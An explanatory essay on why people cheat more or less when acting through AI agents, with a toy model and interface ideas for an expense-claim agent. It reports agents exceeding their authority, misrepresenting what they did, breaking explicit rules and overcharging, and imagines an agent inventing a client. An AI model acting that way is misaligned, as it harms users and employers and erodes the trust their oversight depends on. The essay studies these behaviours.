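*The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) reviews studies in which people behaved less ethically and were more willing to deceive when acting through AI. Gratch also worked on the ticket and car experiments, which found the opposite. The review starts from research on people who act through human agents. They can believe they are acting ethically while showing less benevolence, receiving less blame and expecting less retaliation. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2023) gives a similar explanation. Colleagues normally form bonds and call one another out for bad behaviour, and these checks weaken when people deal with each other through virtual assistants.

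This could explain why people are readier to deceive in negotiations. It doesn't explain the die rolls so well, because people who reported their own rolls had no colleague to call them out and faced no penalty for lying. It also doesn't explain why anyone would offer more tickets through an agent.

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) reviewed 138 experiments on how people interact with machines and noted "seemingly inconsistent findings". The 2020 version of the review proposes an explanation in which people react less emotionally to machines than to other people. This helps when emotions cause trouble. For example, simulated stock markets had smaller bubbles with automated traders, and people disclosed partner violence more often to a computer. But it does harm when emotions such as guilt keep people generous.

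Most of this evidence is about people dealing with a machine rather than acting through one. But in one experiment in the review, people who delegated a task felt less pleasure at good results and less anger at bad ones when the agent was an algorithm instead of a person. People are likely to lie more if using a machine also weakens guilt, and to cooperate more steadily if it weakens anger or disappointment.

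The explanation fits almost any result once the result is known, and some evidence goes against it. People usually refuse low offers because they are angry, so calmer people should accept more of them, but people with agents accepted fewer. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt and how much they feared punishment, but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

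The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* attributes the good results to agents committing people to a plan, which leaves them less chance to react emotionally to what others do. It presents the cheating results as a separate problem with delegation, doesn't try to reconcile the two, and lists as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Commitment is a plausible explanation for games with many rounds, but someone who makes a single ticket offer has no later rounds in which to give up.

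### A simple model

Two of these ideas can work together. Deciding in advance may make a selfish reward less tempting, while vague instructions may make it less uncomfortable to ask for. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a person acts selfishly when

salience × gain > explicitness × moral cost

Salience (how strongly the reward stands out) and explicitness both run from 0 to 1. If the gain is 10 and the moral cost is 8, the model predicts the following:

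| Situation | Salience × gain | Explicitness × moral cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding in person | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 8 = 8 | Selfish |
| Exact instructions in advance | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 1 × 8 = 8 | Fair |
| Vague instructions in advance | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | Selfish |

The same person can therefore become fairer with one machine and go back to being selfish with another. This seems to explain why the experiments disagree, since most of the fairness experiments required exact instructions and the worst cheating occurred with the dial.

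The model leaves out the possibility that machines change how much people gain from acting badly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* treats AI as changing what people can do, and therefore how others respond and what everyone earns, while the psychological burden of acting badly stays the same. This matters in group games, where the reward for paying nothing depends on what the others do.

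### Where the model fails

The die-roll rules were exact, so explicitness was 1, and people wrote them in advance, so salience was no higher than for people who reported their own rolls. According to the model, anyone who would be honest in person should also write honest rules, so at least 95% of rule writers should have been honest. Only about 75% were. Choosing different values for the gain and the moral cost doesn't remove this mismatch, because lower salience can only make lying less attractive in the model.

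Something else must have made lying easier for the rule writers. One candidate is distance, the psychological buffer that Zoe Rahwan suggested in an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the model, distance would be another fraction that reduces the moral cost whenever a machine makes the report. Suppose people's moral costs are spread evenly between 0 and 200, so that the 5% with a moral cost below the gain of 10 lie in person. With salience at 0.7, a distance of 0.14 makes everyone with a moral cost below 50 lie, because 0.14 × 50 = 0.7 × 10. That is 25% of people, as in the experiment. Adding an explicitness of 0.5 for the example sets and about 0.3 for the dial gives 50% and 85%, which also match the experiment.

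The good fit is very weak evidence for the model, because three adjustable numbers can match three results. The same distance also makes the model's prediction about tickets wrong. The model now predicts that the person with a moral cost of 8 would act selfishly through an agent even with exact instructions, because a temptation of 7 exceeds the reduced cost of 0.14 × 8, or about 1.1. But in the experiment, people offered slightly more through agents.

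Perhaps distance from the act matters for lying but not for sharing. Someone who writes a rule to report a die roll of 1 as a 6 hasn't yet lied about any roll, because the software makes the false report later. But telling an agent to offer 4 tickets already decides what the other person will get. This is a guess, and the ChatGPT dictator game by Tontrup and Sprigman counts against it.

The number of lies may also help explain the disagreement. With the rolls that Köbis and colleagues used, a person who reported in person and wanted the full 60 cents had to lie eight times. A rule writer entered five false numbers on one form. If each false number feels as bad as a lie told in person, the model predicts that only about 6% of rule writers will cheat. If the whole form feels like a single lie, it predicts 28%, close to the actual figure. The exact percentages depend on an invented assumption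 about how much lying bothers different people, but the gap between them shows how much the prediction depends on what people count as one lie.

This explanation also fits the ticket offers, because a proposer makes one offer either way. It fits the collective-risk games less well, because there a single setting can replace ten separate refusals to pay. If people find it easier to be selfish once than ten times, agents should have more often paid nothing. Terrucha and colleagues found that they did so less often, whether there were three payment options or five.

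People may also have got the idea of lying from the form itself. Three new versions of the die-roll task could help tell these explanations apart. The table shows how honest each explanation predicts people will be, relative to those who report the same number of rolls in person.

| New version | A machine makes lying easier | One form replaces many lies | The form suggests lying |
|---|---|---|---|
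| People report each roll after seeing it, and software passes the report on | Falls | No change | No change |
| People write rules for ten rolls, with no machine | No change | Falls | Falls |
| People write rules for one roll, with no machine | No change | No fall | Falls |

More than one of these explanations could be true, in which case honesty would fall in several versions but by different amounts.

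Testing the original model would require an experiment that varies both explicitness and timing. In the ticket game, some proposers could type an exact offer and others could set a dial running from "generous" to "profitable". Half of each group would decide well before the game and half during it. If the model is right, people will be fairest when they type an exact offer in advance, and deciding early will not make people with the dial any fairer. If people with the dial are as generous as those who type a number, vagueness may encourage lying without making people less fair.

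## How should an agent's interface take instructions?

Suppose a saleswoman returns from a work trip and gives an agent her expense claim with the instruction "get me the best result." Her employer pays for her own meals and for dinners with clients. She has a $90 receipt for a dinner she split equally with an old friend, so she may claim $45. She has also forgotten a $24 airport parking charge that she may claim. An agent that finds the charge on her bank statement can honestly get her $69, or it can get her $114 by also listing the friend as a client.

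Her instruction fits both claims. Software that rejected such instructions would cost her the $24, so the designer has to keep the help while making the false $45 harder to request, or to receive by accident. A guardrail message can forbid the agent to invent clients, but the designer can also change what the saleswoman sees and does:

| Feature | What she would see | Tested with people who delegate? |
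|---|---|---|
| Stating the act | A box for the name of each dinner guest | Yes, with die rolls |
| Preview | The finished claim, before it goes out | Yes, with die rolls |
| Questions | "Was a client at this dinner?" | No, only with language models |
| Doing it herself | A blank form, with a button to hand it over | The option, but not the default |
| Honesty pledge | A promise to sign before she starts | No |
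| Record | A notice that the software keeps her instructions | No |

### Making the user state the act

If the form has a box for the dinner guest, the saleswoman has to type a client's name to get the extra $45. That should deter some people, because typing a lie themselves probably feels worse than letting the software fill it in.

Requiring explicit instructions is the interface feature with the best evidence. In the die-roll experiments, about 25% of people cheated when they had to enter a number for each face, compared with about 85% of those who set a dial. The gap would probably be smaller on an expense form, because the two interfaces in the experiments differed in more than explicitness.

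People cheated about as much when they typed instructions into an empty text box as when they gave exact rules, so a slider marked "maximize my refund" may be worse than a text box. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding any interface that makes it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. People using Engelmann and colleagues' slider cheated less when its labels mentioned cheating. A company is unlikely to use such labels in its expense software, but it could label an option "a client was present" instead of "maximum reimbursement".

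Answering questions takes the user's time. If she has to answer one about each of 40 receipts, she might as well fill in the form herself. The software can read dates and prices, though, so it only needs to ask about things a receipt doesn't show, such as who was at the table.

### Showing the claim before it goes out

The agent could instead draft the whole claim, including a line for a $90 client dinner, and wait for her approval. She can then correct the line if she never wanted to cheat, and if she was hoping the agent would cheat for her, she can no longer say she didn't know about it.

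Engelmann and colleagues' table of example reports, which was very similar to a preview, didn't reduce cheating. It did help people predict their earnings, so a preview may still help honest users catch mistakes.

Honest users do seem to need that help. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't want. Some agents had exceeded their authority, and others had misrepresented what they had done. The researchers then showed examples to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, and those who had never experienced a particular failure thought it harder to notice than those who had.

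These are opinions about what people would notice, and much of the Reddit data comes from programmers. Still, if the invented client is on line 17 of 40, the saleswoman could easily miss it. The preview could start with the lines containing any fact that came from neither her nor a receipt. That seems sensible, but it is inferred from these complaints and hasn't been tested.

Previews also take time to read. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one user who "babysat" most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work by hand.

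### Asking when the instruction is ambiguous

An agent could save her most of that reading by stopping only at the doubtful receipt, provided it does stop there. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when ten language models check with the user before acting. Each of 156 short scenarios gave an instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file after a request to clean up a folder. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

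For 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally also had the models carry out the task with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

The cause isn't clear, because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tasks never mentioned permission, and the model had to work out the action for itself. But every task gave the model a way to ask the user a question.

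A company that tests its expense agent by showing it the friend's dinner and asking what it would do may therefore get a reassuring answer that doesn't predict how the agent behaves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had agreed with the human judges more often than any other model. A crude rule that Pochampally wrote to look for certain words agreed with the judges more often than eight of the ten models. But the rule changed its answer in only 9 of 48 cases when one important detail of a scenario changed, such as whether the user could undo the action.

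The models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. This is a bad combination for expense claims, because an employee can usually correct them later but her employer relies on them. Pochampally tested each detail in only a few kinds of situation, so the pattern may not hold in others.

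Clear rules worked much better. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. So an instruction such as "ask before entering a guest who isn't named by the user or on the receipt" is more promising than telling the agent to use its judgment. But Vaid's coding agents often broke an explicit rule when something in their surroundings suggested that cheating was acceptable.

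DelegationBench is only indirect evidence about honesty. Almost all its scenarios involve harmless actions that the user may not have authorised, and none of the people in the study delegated anything. Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded it in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so less often when they asked first, but agents that ask may be more careful in general.

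The type of question probably also matters. If the agent asks "May I enter this as a client dinner?", the saleswoman can get the false claim by typing "yes". When Pochampally sent an automatic yes to 120 simple requests for permission, the models went ahead in 117 cases. If the agent asks "Who was at this dinner?", she has to make up the lie herself. The die-roll results suggest fewer people would do this, but nobody appears to have compared the two questions.

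Frequent questions would annoy people. Three computer science students judged the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. In 69 of those, the majority thought the agent should just act, but the models didn't act right away in 19% to 29% of such cases. Some of their questions were also clumsy. Nearly half of those that got the automatic yes also offered an alternative, asked about timing or requested information, and a plain yes often didn't resolve them.

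### Letting people do it themselves

Köbis and colleagues suggest that an interface should always let people do the task themselves, and could even make that the default. People who reported their own die rolls were honest 95% of the time, so less delegation should lead to fewer false reports.

When participants could choose whether to use the machine, about half declined. If those who declined were as honest as people who were never offered a machine, having the choice would reduce cheating from 85% to about 45% with the dial, and from 25% to about 15% with exact rules. This estimate is rough because the two groups may differ. Having the choice didn't make those who delegated any more honest.

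Making manual entry the default is only a proposal, since none of these experiments tested it. Most participants preferred to do such short tasks themselves, but someone with 40 receipts will probably look for a way to delegate them.

The designer could instead have the agent collect the receipts, find the parking charge and add everything up, and have the saleswoman enter the guests and purpose of each dinner. She would delegate most of the effort but still make the statements that only she can vouch for. This might keep people nearly as honest as when they do everything themselves, unless merely sending a statement through software makes lying easier.

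### Pledges and records

The form could also ask her to promise, before she gives any instruction, that the claim will contain only business costs. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) compared many such promises in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* and found that some wordings work better than others. The study is fairly relevant because it used the same kind of tax task as Köbis and colleagues, but none of the delegation experiments included a promise.

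A pledge that works for people who report their own income may work less well for people who delegate the report to an agent. Someone who promises to "answer honestly" may not think the promise covers what an agent writes for her, so the pledge should probably mention the agent's claim. A pledge takes only a few seconds, but people who sign one every month may stop reading it.

Keeping a record of her instructions could also deter her, because her employer could later check what she requested. It could protect her too if the agent invented the client without being asked. Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether people would ask for fewer lies if an auditor might read the log. Many of their participants asked for lies in typed or selected instructions that the researchers could read, but they faced no penalty for doing so.

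A log might also encourage users to hint at dishonest requests rather than state them, since "get me the best result" looks more innocent in an audit than "list my friend as a client". The software would therefore need to keep the user's first message, the agent's questions, her answers and the draft she approved. These records would contain more information about where she went and whom she met, which she may reasonably dislike.

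### Would people choose the more honest agent?

These features don't help if people prefer software without them. The saleswoman gains $45 at her employer's expense by choosing the agent that invents a client. In the supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could pick an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones. A company that sells directly to people making claims may therefore lose customers by including these features.

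The incentive to cheat changes when the potential victim can see how the agent works and take their business elsewhere. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied a market in which sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. A buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it is worth 10 points. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

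Suppose nothing holds sellers to account and buyers expect them to be selfish. Buyers then expect to get the cheap treatment at the full price. That treatment solves their problem half the time, so their expected gain is 5 minus the price. With prices in whole points, they will pay at most 3, which gives the buyer 2 points and the seller 1. Now suppose buyers can see that a seller's language model has the goal of maximizing the two sides' total gain. Giving the cheap treatment for a big problem would lower that total, so buyers can expect a cure whether their problem is big or small. Competition should then bring the price to 5. The buyer gains 5, and the seller still earns 1 on average, because treatment costs 4 on average. In theory, showing the goal doubles the combined gain from 3 to 6.

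In the experiments, most human sellers handed their decisions to a language model when they could, and more did so when they could choose its goal. The two most popular goals by far were maximizing the total gain and maximizing the seller's own profit. Sellers whose models had goals that included other people's interests outcompeted the rest when buyers could see the goal, but the gains in efficiency disappeared when buyers couldn't see it.

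A visible goal can still allow cheating. In simulations where sellers had to solve the buyer's problem but could charge for more treatment than they gave, models with the goal of maximizing the total gain overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging doesn't reduce the total, because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Models with the goal of equal outcomes charged the honest price 98% of the time. An expense agent with the goal of "maximizing value for everyone" could likewise list the friend as a client, because doing so would only move $45 from the employer to the saleswoman.

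Erlei also warns that sellers' claims about their software may be "cheap talk" unless a regulator backs them. Buyers in the experiment could rely on what they saw, but an employer would need some way to check what an agent is really set to do.

Demand for ethical agents may not last, even if they are reliably labeled. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* models people who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through agents. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, while an unrestricted one can also defect. Each player sees which kind the other has chosen. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other side does too.

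In an invented example of the problem, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides cooperate. If only a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates when moral agents are unavailable, because a stranger is too likely to be selfish. When moral agents are available, 40% of the conditional cooperators use one, which is the share at which they find the two kinds of agent equally attractive.

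| Type of person | Agent | Share of population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Unrestricted | 75% | 1.40 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unrestricted | 15% | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator | Moral | 10% | 0.75 |

People earn more on average than the 1 point they would get without moral agents, but selfish people gain the most because they can exploit anyone whose agent must cooperate. Under the model's assumption that types who earn more become more common, conditional cooperators become rarer. When they fall to one in six of the population, nobody wants a moral agent any more.

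This is a theory about how a population might change over a long time, with no data on real users. The result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted agent, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts a moral agent and selfish people lose their advantage. An employer can do something similar by paying only expense claims that come through software it trusts. Expense claims aren't a prisoner's dilemma between strangers, but in both cases the more ethical agent is more likely to stay in use when the person at risk has a say in the choice of agent.

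### Who is responsible for a vague instruction?

Two US cases show how differently the law can treat software that pursues a broad aim. The first concerns Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce product reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, complained that Rytr wrote genuine-sounding reviews from "minimal input". A user could ask for a good review and get convincing details they had never supplied. In December 2024, the FTC approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering its review-writing service.

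The FTC set that ban aside in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). A company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive, but the FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint hadn't shown that Rytr did so. Rytr had legitimate uses, such as writing first drafts for users to edit. The complaint also didn't allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew or should have known of one. The FTC added that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

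Users don't get the same protection. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the rule against fake reviews still applies, and that the FTC now seems more interested in people who publish them than in the tools they use. If employers and courts took the same view of expense claims, the saleswoman would be held responsible for the invented client, however vague her instruction was. The maker of her software could be in more trouble if it had reason to know about the lie. A log full of requests to invent clients might give it that reason, so some companies may prefer not to keep logs.

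In the second case, the software's maker did have to change it. RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents, and Köbis and colleagues quote its marketing, which promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Wanting higher rents is legal, but the Justice Department sued in August 2024 over the software's methods, which allegedly included using confidential data from competing landlords.

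Köbis and colleagues call this unlawful price-fixing, but the federal case against RealPage ended without a trial or any such finding. RealPage agreed to the terms of the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without admitting anything. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a judge had approved the settlement, and a July court filing from the Justice Department (2026) confirms that the judgment is in force.

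Other claims against RealPage continued. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' lawsuits against RealPage and large landlords. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage has argued that the federal settlement disposes of the states' antitrust claims, and that the states disagree.

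The settlement lets landlords keep using software to seek higher rents, but it restricts how the software may do so. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that RealPage may not use competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage must also make sure that certain features don't help competing landlords align their prices, and a court-appointed monitor checks that it complies. An employer could treat expense software the same way, by letting employees ask for the best result but forbidding the agent to enter a guest nobody has named.
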